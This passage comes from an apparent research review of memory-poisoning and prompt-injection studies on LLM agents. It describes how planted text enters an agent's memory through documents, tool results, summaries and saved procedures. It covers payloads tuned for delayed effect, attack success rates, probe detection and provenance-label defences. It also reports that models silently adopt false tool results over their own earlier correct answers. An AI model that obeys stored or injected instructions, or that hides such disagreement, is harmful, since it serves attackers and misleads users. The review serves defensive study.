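Every model acted on most of the agent-action memories when the task was related to them. Claude did too, although it had saved only 6.5% of them from documents, less than a tenth of the next-lowest rate.

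Claude saw very different things at the two stages, so these results don't show that it distrusts documents and trusts its memory. In the first stage, the user asked only a question about a file, but the file contained an instruction to save something, and Claude often recognised the trick. It openly refused in 61% of the agent-action trials in which it saved nothing, typically telling the user that the file contained a hidden instruction. The other models refused in 2–15% of such trials and otherwise mostly answered the question without comment. In the later session, Claude saw a sentence about what the user wanted, in a file of other memories about the user. Nothing in that sentence indicated that it came from a document, so Claude no longer had the evidence that had made it suspicious.

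Claude had let through too few memories to measure anything, so the later test used versions that models wrote when told plainly to save them. When a model refused, the researchers substituted the wording of a more compliant model, as they did for 43.5% of Claude's agent-action memories. The test is therefore a fair measure of how Claude reads a store that another system has filled, but a poor one of how it reads its own notes.

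A better comparison may be between the 60% of records that Claude acted on and the 56.5% that it saved when the user asked. The similarity could be a coincidence, because saving and acting are different, but it would also be expected if Claude treated a record about the user's wishes much like the user's own word. Either source loss or a false premise would lead Claude to do that. To show special trust in memory, Claude would have to trust its records more than the user's own word.

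Claude used 69% of the false memories in related conversations, even though the system prompt that the researchers reconstructed for it includes a warning that stored memories may be malicious and an instruction to ignore suspicious ones. Most of the false memories, such as a preference for a brand of refrigerator, would not look suspicious.

The refusals bear on whether a record can overcome a trained value. If the refused memories were spread evenly over related and unrelated tasks, Claude would have refused to save about 44 of the 100 agent-action memories in the related tasks, and it failed to act on 40. These could be mostly the same memories, in which case Claude mostly did not act on those it had refused to save. On the same assumption, DeepSeek with behavior goals would have refused to save about 32 of the 100 memories in the related tasks. It failed to use only 15, so it would have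 used at least 17 that it had refused to save.

Even that is weak evidence that a model's value was overridden. A model may decline to write down a user's supposed illness for privacy reasons and still take the illness into account when a record mentions it. In this experiment, as in the earlier ones, the models were not directly asked to carry out the harmful act.

### Contextual assimilation and the lack of opportunity

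On unrelated agent tasks, the use rate fell to 6–17%. Pulipaka and colleagues explain the drop with contextual assimilation, their term for when a model follows a record that fits the task while still serving the user. When the memory is unrelated to the task, following it would mean doing something the user clearly didn't ask for, so the model usually ignores it.

This fits well with the explanation that the model keeps its values but believes something false, and it counts against the idea that models obey whatever the store contains. But part of the fall can be explained without the model's judgment. The researchers made the unrelated tasks by shuffling tasks and files between workspaces. If a memory tells the agent to drop a clause from job offers and the task contains no job offer, even a perfectly obedient agent can't comply. The remaining 6–17% may come from memories with a wide scope,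 such as a rule about every finished file, though the rates don't show this directly.

The researchers also tested the whole chain on related tasks, where the attack succeeded in 41–74% of behavior cases and 3–66% of agent-action cases, depending on the model. Multiplying the stage rates given above gives 39–78% for behavior and 4–79% for agent actions, which is close to the measured range for behavior but too high at the upper end for agent actions. In the full chain, the models worked from what they had saved from the document, which may have been less clear than the text they wrote when asked directly. The false memories that survived the write step may also have been milder than average.

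### Signals inside the model

Pulipaka and colleagues also studied what happens inside a model as it reads a poisoned document. They needed access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text, so they used open models such as Gemma-4-26B and Qwen-3.6-35B. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from these activations whether a document contained the payload.

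The usual score for a probe is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen poisoned document above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99 depending on the model, and the signal was strongest in the middle and late layers. A probe trained on one model scored only about 0.5 on another. After the researchers rotated one model's activations to line up with the other's, it scored 0.74–0.85, close to the 0.77–0.88 of comparable probes trained on the target model itself. The models seem to represent the attack in partly similar ways.

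A second analysis measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input when computing the next step. Models that were vulnerable to the attack gave the payload more attention in successful trials than in failed ones. Qwen averaged 1.4 versus 0.8, though these values can only be compared within the same model. Attention alone was not enough for the attack to succeed, since GPT-OSS-20B also attended to the payload but never saved the false memory.

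These measurements show that the information needed to spot a poisoned document is present in the model as it reads, but not that the model recognises the document as an attack. The payload is a passage about saving memories in the middle of a patent or a court ruling, so a probe could pick it out simply because it is out of place. Both analyses also examine the document rather than the stored record. Testing trust in memory would require running the same probes in a later session, to see whether the model represents false records differently from true ones.

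### Following one poisoned observation through later sessions

Pulipaka and colleagues tested each false memory in a single later session, whereas MemoryDojo, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, follows a poisoned text through a series of sessions. It has 155 such series, called trajectories, built from office, travel, banking and Slack tasks from an older prompt-injection benchmark. In 93 of them all the tasks come from one of these four domains, in 31 the domains alternate, and in the other 31 the memory first takes in about 50 sessions of harmless conversation.

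In MemoryDojo, the attacker only adds one passage to the result of one tool call, normally in the first session. Depending on the domain, the attacker's fixed goal is to make the agent email a trivial greeting to a certain address, transfer ten dollars to an account, recommend a particular hotel or send a certain Slack message. An agent would do any of these for its user, so MemoryDojo can't show whether a stored record can make an agent do something it would otherwise refuse to do.

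Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks with five memory systems, using GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent and to process memory. The table gives the results for trajectories within one domain, with untuned payloads.

| Memory system | What it stores | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on if retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on each session | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% |
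| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% |
| Letta | A small core memory that is always in context, plus archives | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% |
| Memora | Extracted facts linked to full episodes | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% |

The retrieval figures here are shares of all later tasks, including tasks in runs where the system had stored nothing. They therefore already contain the injection rate, and two factors are enough to give the result. For A-MEM,

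0.8984 × 0.2339 = 0.210

which matches the measured 21.0% of later tasks. The product matches for the other four systems too, and that tells us something. If agents had sometimes done what the attacker wanted in a session without the poisoned text, the measured share would be higher than the product. It isn't, so the agents never did this unless the text was in their context. MemoryDojo thus comes close to having a no-memory baseline, though the tasks for which the system retrieved nothing may differ from the others.

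Differences between the systems arise mostly before the model makes any decision. Graphiti keeps the full text of a session but answers searches with short facts about relations, which often leave out the attacker's instruction. Mem0 loses the instruction when it extracts facts. But once Mem0 had stored the poisoned text, it retrieved that text in about 93% of later tasks (56.70/60.75), assuming its runs were of similar length. Memora can retrieve the poisoned text indirectly, when a search finds a harmless fact and the system adds the poisoned episode that the fact came from.

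When the text was in context, the model used it between 23% and 24% of the time in four of the five systems. So although an agent with A-MEM was nearly three times as likely as one with Graphiti to do what the attacker wanted in a later task, the model trusted the text about equally in both.

These use rates are far below the 60–89% that Pulipaka and colleagues found for agent actions. The models and tasks differ, so the gap can't be attributed with certainty to any one cause. It may be that the false memories Pulipaka and colleagues used gave the agent a reason to do the user's task differently, while those in MemoryDojo call for an extra action that doesn't help with the task. This explanation would fit contextual assimilation.

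The trajectories that mix domains show the same pattern. In these runs, which used tuned payloads, an agent using A-MEM acted on the retrieved text in 27% of cases when the new task belonged to the domain the attacker had targeted, and in 5% when it belonged to another domain. With Letta the figures were 66% and 12%. Retrieval fell much less, from 82% to 66% with A-MEM and from 58% to 55% with Letta, so the agents often retrieved the text without acting on it. Lack of opportunity may again explain part of this, for example if an agent working on Slack messages has no means of sending money.

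### How a poisoned record multiplies

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways poisoned text can reach a later session. In persistence, the system retrieves a record it wrote during the attack session. In propagation, it retrieves a record that acquired the attacker's content after that session. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the text it passes to the write step, so the system can't directly copy old records into new ones. A new poisoned record usually appears because the agent mentioned or carried out the attacker's instruction, or because the memory system revised an older note.

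With untuned payloads, most retrievals returned only the original records, from 60% with A-MEM to 82% with Graphiti. Another 1–8% returned only later records, and the rest returned both.

The researchers then tuned the payloads for each memory system. A language model was given a description of the system, proposed wordings and revised them based on their results in a separate set of simulated tasks. Tuning made propagation more common, raising the share of retrievals that included a later record from 40% to 63% with A-MEM and from 23% to 54% with Letta.

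This fits Yang and colleagues' suggestion that an instruction looks more established as records of it accumulate, which would mean that the agent's trust grows with the number of records. But the causation may also run the other way, because an agent that obeys the instruction leaves a record of having done so. More obedience would then produce more poisoned records even if the extra records didn't make the agent more likely to obey. Separating the two effects would require testing the same model with one copy of the poisoned record and then with several, with everything else fixed.

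Time and competition weaken the attack in most systems. When the researchers planted a tuned payload halfway through the trajectory, the share of later tasks affected fell from 44% to 32% with A-MEM and from 46% to 7% with Letta, but rose slightly with Mem0, from 21% to 25%.

In mixed-domain runs that began with about 50 harmless conversations, agents acted on the poisoned text in only 0% to 5% of later tasks. Letta, the most vulnerable system in mixed-domain runs without those conversations, retrieved the poisoned text in 8% of later tasks instead of 56%, and its agent never acted on it. In systems that search by meaning, the harmless records seem to crowd out the poisoned ones, much as a few legitimate records crowded out MINJA's false ones in the previous section. The attack still had some effect in many runs. Memora's agents acted on the poisoned text in only 5% of later tasks, but they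 did so at least once in 45% of runs.

### Acting on first reading and acting after retrieval

MemoryDojo also allows a rough comparison that bears directly on special trust. Yang and colleagues recorded how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in the session where it first read the text, before any memory of it existed. The table compares this rate ("first") with the use rate in later sessions once the system has retrieved the text ("later"). They tested GPT-5.4-mini only with payloads tuned on GPT-5.6-Luna.

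| Memory system | Luna, plain payload: first | later | Luna, tuned payload: first | later | GPT-5.4-mini, tuned payload: first | later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.27% | 23.39% | 19.35% | 47.13% | 51.61% | 25.88% |
| Graphiti | 23.12% | 23.21% | 4.30% | 30.41% | 50.54% | 0.74% |
| Letta | 24.19% | 23.59% | 25.81% | 64.06% | 48.39% | 6.03% |
| Mem0 | 20.97% | 13.93% | 9.68% | 29.33% | 64.52% | 3.75% |
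| Memora | 23.12% | 23.65% | 24.73% | 32.07% | 72.04% | 49.78% |

With plain payloads the two rates are nearly equal in four systems, and with Mem0 the later rate is lower. A two-point gap, as with A-MEM, could easily arise by chance in a test of this size. Position should also have favored the retrieved text, which came directly before the user's request in later sessions. On first reading it was part of a tool result, which should get the lowest priority. If models gave stored text extra trust, these results should show some sign of it, but they show none and match what general compliance with text in context predicts.

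With the tuned payloads, by contrast, the agent acted on the text more often in later tasks that retrieved it than on first reading, in all five systems. With A-MEM, Luna's rate was 19% on first reading and 47% in those later tasks. This shows that an attacker can write for delayed effect, but not that storage gives the text authority, because Yang and colleagues chose these payloads by their effect on later tasks and did not count the session in which the agent first read them. That selection would favor text worded as a rule for future work, which an agent that understood it correctly would have no reason to act on at once. In three of the systems, tuning made the agent less likely to act on first reading.

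GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast, acted on the tuned payloads more often on first reading than after retrieval in every system. With Graphiti, it acted on them half of the time on first reading and almost never after retrieval. DeepSeek V4 Flash acted on them more often after retrieval in four systems and about equally in the fifth, while GLM-5.3-Flash did so more often after retrieval in three systems and less often in two. Because the models received the same payloads, these differences suggest that language models do not generally place special trust in memory.

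These results are not a controlled test of whether the agent gives its own records special trust, even for the plain payloads. The memory systems had often rewritten the text or kept only part of it, which could weaken an instruction but could also turn a suspicious command into a neutral statement of fact. The later tasks were also different, and some may have given the agent a better opportunity to do what the payload called for. The agent sometimes saw several poisoned records at once. A small amount of special trust could therefore exist but be hidden because rewriting damaged the text. The figures do rule out a large effect that survives ordinary processing, at least for Luna and plain payloads.

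### One model in two agents

Whether an agent acts on a stored record also depends on how its software uses memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* presents MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases, and applies it to OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Both ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so any difference between them comes from the software and its prompts.

The study sorts attacks by the route through which text enters memory:

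- A text tells the agent outright to remember something, and the agent does.
- The agent has a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful, and judges that the attacker's claim qualifies.
- The agent summarises its history when the context window fills up or the session ends. An attacker can repeat a claim until the summary treats it as important.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, including any step the attacker slipped in.

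It also lists nine weaknesses that keep these routes open. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or remember which source a claim came from. Two are in the prompts, which describe what to save in vague terms and don't tell the agent to leave out untrusted sources when summarising. The other five are in the system, where typically nothing checks a record before it enters the store. One of these five is specific to agents that improve their own procedures. These agents treat each step that ran without an error as confirmed, so a malicious step that works counts as better confirmed every time the agent repeats it.

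The benchmark's labels differ from those used by Yang and colleagues. Its "attack success rate" is the share of attacks that the agent stored. Its "retrieval success rate" is the share of stored records that later changed what the agent did, so it measures retrieval and use together.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later effect | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
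| Direct instruction to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Instruction that waits for the user to say yes | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repeated claim that survives summarising | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact with no instruction | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Malicious step in a saved procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

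The overall success rate is about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for Hermes, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each of the five attacks that apply to both agents and averaging the results. The later effect differs because Hermes places its stored memory in the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw sees a record only if it decides to search its memory, which it often doesn't do. The model may well have been equally likely to act on the records it saw in both agents.

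A record's position could also matter, since a record in the system prompt has the developer's authority while a search result arrives as tool output. MPBench can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the record being in the context at all. An experimenter could separate them by giving both agents the record in every session and changing only where it appears.

On Hermes, a stored record is always in context, so the later effect is close to a true use rate. It was highest for the two attacks that contain an explicit instruction, at 86% and 93%, and lowest for false facts and invented successes, at 42% and 35%. This fits poorly with contextual assimilation, under which plausible background should work best. It looks more like general compliance, in which the model follows instructions because they are instructions. The comparison is imperfect, however, because an instruction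 leaves less doubt about what the model should do, and a judge can more easily see that a model obeyed an instruction than that a false fact influenced its answer.

These rates may differ in practice, because for email, Slack and web tasks MPBench supplied the poisoned text in a labelled block beside the user's request, whereas an agent would normally fetch it with a tool. MPBench also told the agent to treat the text as untrusted, which should have made storage less likely, so Hermes's rates are striking. The study tested only one model, so it can't show whether a stronger one would have heeded the warning.

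All three studies follow one planted claim at a time. According to Yang and colleagues, the MemPoison benchmark by Gao and colleagues covers records that pass a filter when they are written and become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together or a later event triggers them. Such records have no single use rate, because whether the model acts on one depends on what else is in its context.

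## Comparisons that hold a claim fixed and change its source

A planted record is stored in memory, appears in the context and has no visible source. The experiments so far therefore can't show whether a model believes the record because it gives memory special trust, because it complies with text in its context generally, or because it can't see where the record came from. Separating these explanations requires keeping the claim the same and changing one of the three features at a time.

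Let u(place, source) be the use rate of a claim. The place is either memory or outside text, such as a web page, and the claim's original source is either shown or missing. Special trust is then the difference

u(memory, shown) − u(outside, shown)

and the effect of source loss is

u(memory, missing) − u(memory, shown).

If both differences are near zero and the rates are still high, general compliance is enough to explain the behavior. The first comparison has to show the same source in both places, or it would mix the two effects. Most attack studies measure only u(memory, missing).

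### The written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, offers a standard for judging such results. Its core is a "chain of command", OpenAI's version of an instruction hierarchy (*Our approach to the Model Spec*). In the April 2025 version, platform rules come first, and neither developers nor users can override them (OpenAI, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the second version, puts developers next, then users, then guidelines, with untrusted data ignored by default. The first version, as the blogger thezvi quotes it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, assumed that quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs were untrusted, and required the model to treat any instructions inside them as information.

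Under that rule, a record that a memory tool returns is tool output, so the model shouldn't obey it as an instruction. The rule helps less with records that a product places in the system prompt, or with records that state something about the user instead of giving an order. An agent can treat a false preference only as information and still act on it. A model can apply the ranking to a stored claim only if the record shows who made it.

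### One claim from two speakers

Zhan and colleagues built the benchmark AuthMem-Bench to measure source loss with matched pairs of conversations. In one pair, a customer asks an airline's assistant about the cancellation policy for a reservation made that day. In the first version, the customer adds that their home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the second, the customer doesn't mention a city, but the policy lookup's result includes a third-party report that the user's home city is Asterhaven. The assistant makes the same lookup and gives the same reply in both versions. A write step that drops the source turns both conversations into the same record, "The user's home city is Asterhaven."

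A later request needs a home city but doesn't give one, so the agent has to look for it in memory. The agent should fill in the city if the user named it, but ask first if only the third party did.

The benchmark expresses this with labels that say what a claim may be used for. An authorised claim can support a change to the user's profile or settings. An attested claim records what some source asserted but doesn't show what the user wants. An unendorsed claim can serve as background only. Let Π(ℓ) be the set of uses that the correct label ℓ permits, and Π̂(m) the set of uses that the stored record m implies. The write step has upgraded the claim if

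Π̂(m) ⊄ Π(ℓ)

that is, if the record implies at least one use that the source didn't permit. The third-party report about Asterhaven permits a mention, while the bare record implies that the agent may put the city in the user's profile.

Zhan and colleagues made 350 pairs by combining 50 customer-service conversations with seven kinds of upgrade. In some pairs, a procedure from an outside document becomes the user's standing rule, a tool's recommendation becomes the user's decision, or the assistant's suggestion becomes the user's choice. Under a fixed labelling policy, the user's statements are authorised, the assistant's are attested and anything from a tool is unendorsed. The policy is strict because it treats a reading from the airline's own booking system the same as a stranger's report.

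### What the write step keeps

The first of the benchmark's three modules tests the write step. Zhan and colleagues combined seven models with seven sets of writing instructions, five of which they adapted from Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta. They did not test the complete memory systems. Another model judged the records and found upgraded claims in 48 of the 49 combinations.

The table averages over the seven sets of instructions. The last column divides the third column of figures by the second.

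| Model | Stored when the user said it | Stored when someone else did | Upgraded, share of all cases | Upgraded, share of those stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.6% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 36.5% | 12.7% | 6.0% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% | 39.4% | 30.4% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5% | 23.8% | 20.2% | 85% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 66.2% | 34.4% | 25.5% | 74% |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.9% | 36.8% | 20.7% | 56% |
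| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.4% | 23.6% | 16.4% | 69% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro upgraded almost six times as large a share of all claims as GPT-5.5 did, mostly because GPT-5.5 stored far fewer of them. A claim that isn't stored can't lose its source, so a model that saved nothing would have a perfect score by this measure. The only combination without upgrades, GPT-5.5 with one version of Mem0's instructions, stored none of the 350 claims that came from someone other than the user. With another set of instructions, GPT-5.5 upgraded only 6.6% of all claims, but these were 23 of the 25 it had stored.

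Omitting a claim isn't always a failure, however. The combination that stored none of the 350 outside claims still stored 184 of the 350 that the user had made, which is close to what a careful assistant would do. Every model stored the user's statements more often than the same claims from elsewhere. A claim's source evidently affects whether the models save it, but they often leave the source out of the sentence they write.

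The instructions explain part of this. GPT-5.5 upgraded the 23 of 25 stored claims just mentioned when it was instructed not to add any information about where a claim came from. It upgraded 13 of 44 under LangMem's instructions, which call for caveats on anything uncertain or reported.

To control for omission, Zhan and colleagues also marked the claim in the conversation and told the models to store it. The share stored rose from 25.3% to 83.5%, and the share upgraded rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. When they also told the models to preserve who had said what, upgrades fell to 9.9% with almost no loss in storage. They conclude that the main weakness lies in the models, because better instructions didn't remove it, but the results vary by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's upgrades fell from 197 in 350 cases to 2, so its source loss was almost entirely due to what it had been asked to write. GPT-5.4 mini's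 upgrades fell only from 191 to 104.

### Acting on the stored sentence

The second module leaves out the write step. Zhan and colleagues gave each model a ready-made record and the later request, then counted how often the model's first action used exactly the tool and values suggested in the record. The table shows averages across the seven models.

| What the model saw | Acted, claim not from the user | Acted, claim from the user |
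|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0% | 0% |
| Bare sentence | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Sentence that names its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Bare sentence and a general warning | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Bare sentence and the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Sentence that names its source and the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| Bare sentence, every record labelled unendorsed | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The top row is the no-memory baseline. No model guessed the value there, so the record caused every action in the other rows.

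With the bare sentence, the models took 50.3% of the actions that the source had not authorised. They took authorised actions at almost the same rate, because the sentence and the request were identical in both cases and no model could have told the two apart.

Naming the source in the sentence ("A third-party report says that…") lowered the unauthorised rate from 50.3% to 40.5%. The drop ranged from 16 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro to less than 4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the notation above, source loss accounts for 9.8 points, so about four fifths of the unauthorised actions remained when the record named its source. General compliance could explain these, since a model that needs a city may simply use one it finds in its context. The models may also have judged that a report about someone's home city was good enough to complete a form, which is not unreasonable.

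The general warning that the memory might be distorted or unreliable nearly stopped GLM-5.2 from using records (3.1%) but had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro (45.1%). Zhan and colleagues observe that the warning suppressed legitimate and illegitimate actions equally. But they attached it only to the bare sentence, which gave the models no way to tell the two apart. It might have worked better with records that named their source.

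Labels worked best by far. However, the prompt that introduced them also included the rule that an unendorsed record could not settle a protected value without the user's confirmation. The fall from 40.5% to 2.7% therefore reflects that rule as well as clearer information about the source. It shows that most of these models can respect a record's source when told how it should affect their actions. GPT-5.4 mini did so less reliably, taking 33.1% of the unauthorised actions with labelled bare sentences and 13.4% when the labelled sentence also named its source.

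### Carrying the source through to the action

The third module runs the whole chain, from the original conversation to the later action. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the records and acted on them. In between, Qwen3.7-Max identified the message each record was based on, and ordinary code converted the sender's role into a label.

Without labels, the agent took the unauthorised action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%). With labels, it never did, and it completed 40.0% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 39.7% without them. The 16.9% rate is much lower than the 50.3% in the second module mainly because the write step often omitted the claim. It stored the claim in only 139 of the 350 cases, and the agent acted on 42.4% of those. Omission also limits how many legitimate tasks the agent can complete, since a label can't restore a preference that the write step never saved.

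Zhan and colleagues chose the two models using some of the same data. On the 70 held-out pairs, unauthorised actions fell from ten to none, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. They also assume that an attacker can't change the roles the software attaches to messages.

AuthMem-Bench varies who made a claim and whether the record shows who made it, but the agent always reads the claim as memory. The benchmark therefore measures the effect of losing a claim's source, not whether agents trust a claim more because it is in their memory.

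### Tool results and plain text

Other researchers have changed the channel, meaning the kind of message that carries a claim to the model. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) starts from the worry that an agent might save an unchecked guess to memory and retrieve it days later in a format that looks like a database lookup, although nobody has learned anything new in the meantime.

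The experiments used a simpler, artificial task with Claude Opus 5. The model had to report which of three colour codes belonged to an item, or abstain if it lacked sufficient basis to answer. Bronder planted an unsupported code and moved it between parts of the conversation. The table gives the number of trials in which the model adopted a wrong planted code.

| Where the planted code appeared | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
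|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | – | – |
| In an earlier message from the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | – |
| In a tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| In a tool result marked as unchecked | 15 of 24 | – | – |
| In plain text beside the user's question | – | – | 60 of 60 |

In the first two studies, the tool result worked better than plain text, possibly because the task directed the model to it rather than because it was a tool result. The opening message had told the model to retrieve a particular record, and only the tool result was that record. In the third study, Bronder announced both a tool result and a plain-text record in advance and put them in the same message. The task then pointed to both equally, and the plain text worked every time.

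The third study doesn't prove that the two channels are equal, because with rates this close to 100%, a small advantage for either one could not have appeared. Anthropic's interface also requires a tool result to follow a tool call and to come before any plain text in the same message, so the channel, its link to a tool call and its position all changed together. The studies cover one model and one task, and the rate for tool results halved between two runs four days apart for reasons Bronder could not identify.

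The earlier assistant message presented the claim as something the model itself had said, and Claude adopted the false code in none of the 46 scorable trials. This is weak evidence against the idea that models trust their own past statements just because they are their own, though Claude may have ignored the message because the task asked for something else.

Marking the tool result as unchecked left adoption of false codes about the same. In trials where the planted code was right, correct answers fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. The marked version also had ten extra fields and a different order, so the word "unchecked" may not be responsible. In a separate run, Claude also had a reliable tool for verifying the code, and the prompt invited it to check. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time. The task was simple, and this result may not hold for harder ones.

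Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, found that some smaller models were more likely to accept a false claim from one source than from another. (In their title, "memory" means the knowledge in a model's weights.) They presented the same false answer to a factual question either as the result of a tool call or as a retrieved passage. The passage misled Qwen2.5-7B less often than the tool result did, by 35 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B less often by 11. Three other models showed no clear difference. Llama also accepted correct answers 12 points less often when they appeared in a passage, which suggests that the format made it less likely to accept answers in general. The comparison used a single run for each model.

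The same study measured how strongly models defer to outside text. When a tool contradicted an answer they had previously got right, four instruction-tuned models kept that answer in only 6.5–17.1% of cases. Two annotators read 120 responses in which models had repeated a false tool result and found that none of them mentioned the disagreement, so a user would have no sign that the model had ever given a different answer.

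### User messages, tool descriptions and tool outputs

Channels matter more clearly when the text contains an instruction to do something harmful. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, tested 98 attacks on ten open models. They put an identical malicious instruction either in the user's message or in material from a tool, usually the description that tells a model what the tool does. Their main measure is

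SAS_trust = ASR_tool − ASR_chat+T

where ASR is the attack success rate and chat+T means that the instruction was in the user's message but the model had the same tools available. This last condition is important. When the researchers simply gave the models tools, without moving the instruction, compliance rose from 24.3% to 52.5% in models that their developers had trained for agent work, and from 54.0% to 77.7% in general-purpose models.

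The average score was −11.6 points for the agent models and −35.8 for the general-purpose ones. Syed and Yasaei conclude that agent models discount instructions from tools much less. This smaller discount seems to come from greater caution towards users rather than greater trust in tools. Attacks through tools succeeded about equally often in both groups, at 41% and 42%, and the groups differed mainly in how often they obeyed the same instruction from the user.

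This study also gave models the harmful request directly, which the memory attacks did not do. If outside text could override a model's trained values, the attack should succeed more often through a tool than when the user asks. It clearly did so in only one model, GPT-OSS 120B, where it succeeded 47.3% of the time through the tool and 36.7% when the user asked. In seven models the attack succeeded significantly less often through the tool, and in the other two there was no clear difference. The study didn't test stored records, but its results give no general support to the idea that a model will carry out requests from other text that it would refuse from its user.

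Attacks in tool descriptions succeeded far more often than attacks in tool outputs. The rates were 53.3% and 6.7% with agent models, and 46.0% and 16.7% with general-purpose ones. Syed and Yasaei interpret this to mean that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data. The rates come from two different sets of attacks, one with 50 cases and one with 24, so the wording of the attacks may have contributed to the difference. A model also reads descriptions while choosing a tool, when an instruction has more chance to take effect.

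Moving the same instruction to the system prompt gave 49.7% and 56.5%, 9 and 15 points more than in the tool material. MPBench did not determine how much a record's position matters by itself. Syed and Yasaei's figures suggest that position alone has a moderate effect, at least for explicit instructions in open models.

They also examined the internals of two of the models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. Probes separated malicious from harmless text with high accuracy when trained and tested on the same channel. But a probe trained on user messages performed close to chance on tool descriptions, and vice versa. Style could explain part of this drop, since tool descriptions don't read like user messages. Even so, the result suggests that the probes Pulipaka and colleagues trained on poisoned documents might not detect the same content once it is stored as a record.

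### Claimed sources and forged ones

A claim can also appear to come from a better source without leaving its channel, because the text itself can name one. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how such claims combine with the answer a model already favours. Take 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and suppose a calculator reports 137. Let q be the probability that the model gives each answer before it sees the report, and p the probability afterwards. For the proposed answer v and an alternative y, the researchers fit

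log [p(v) / p(y)] = w · log [q(v) / q(y)] + φ

where w is the weight that the model gives to its earlier opinion and φ is the push from the report. (They write the weight as 1 + a.) The push depends partly on cues about the source, such as whether the text comes from a user or a tool and what it says about its own origin. For a perfectly rational reasoner w is 1. In nine models doing arithmetic, it was between 0.20 and 0.65.

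For example, if the model first considers 127 eight times as likely as 137, a w of 0.4 shrinks those odds to 8^0.4, or about 2.3 to 1. A report that triples the odds of 137 would then change the answer, while a rational reasoner would need one that multiplies them by more than eight.

The researchers presented the same value as a user's statement, as a tool's observation, and as a user's claim that a calculator had produced it. The value had more influence when it appeared in the tool role or when the user mentioned a calculator. So some of the apparent trust in a channel is trust in a description of the source, which anyone can write. The experiments tested open models on sums and scientific problems, which differ from user preferences because a model cannot work out a preference for itself.

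In the same study, models asked to solve a set of logic problems adopted a proposed answer in 93–100% of cases, even though they had correctly rejected it when asked only to check it. A model can therefore use a claim it is able to recognise as false, so its failure to recheck a record doesn't show that it found the record convincing.

Kawada and Kellis also prove a limit on what source wording can achieve. They distinguish three kinds of provenance: claimed (what a text says about its origin), role-based (its position in the conversation), and authenticated (established by something outside the text). If two sources could produce exactly the same transcript, no rule based only on the transcript can determine which one did. Anyone who can write the relevant part of the transcript therefore gets whatever trust the model gives the better source.

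A memory record can therefore name a source and still mislead, because an attacker who controls the wording can attribute the claim to the user. The labels in AuthMem-Bench partly avoid this because code derives them from the roles of the original messages rather than from the record's text. They still depend on a model to pick the right message and on software to keep the roles intact.

### The same text labelled as memory

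Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, come closest to comparing memory with outside text. They studied outdated records in four small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one scenario, the calendar lists a meeting in Room B, but a stored note lists it in Room A. They measured how often the model chose the outdated room. Both the note and the calendar entry were text in the prompt, so the study involved no real memory system or tool.

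When the prompt contained only the note, the models followed it 92–100% of the time, which is reasonable if they have no other information. With the calendar entry present, the smallest model followed a plain note 19% of the time and the others almost never did. Hu and Ramachandran then varied four features of the note in all 16 combinations. The table gives each feature's effect in percentage points, calculated as the average over the eight combinations with the feature minus the average over the eight without it.

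| Feature of the outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heading that identifies it as notes | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Dated later than the calendar entry | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed before the calendar entry | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A heading that identified the text as notes made every model rely on it less, whereas special trust in memory would have made them rely on it more. The later date had the largest effect on the two bigger models, and a one-day difference was enough. A separate test showed that the larger models read dates correctly, so they may have reached a false conclusion by following a sensible rule, to prefer newer information. This fits the explanation that a model acts reasonably on a false premise.

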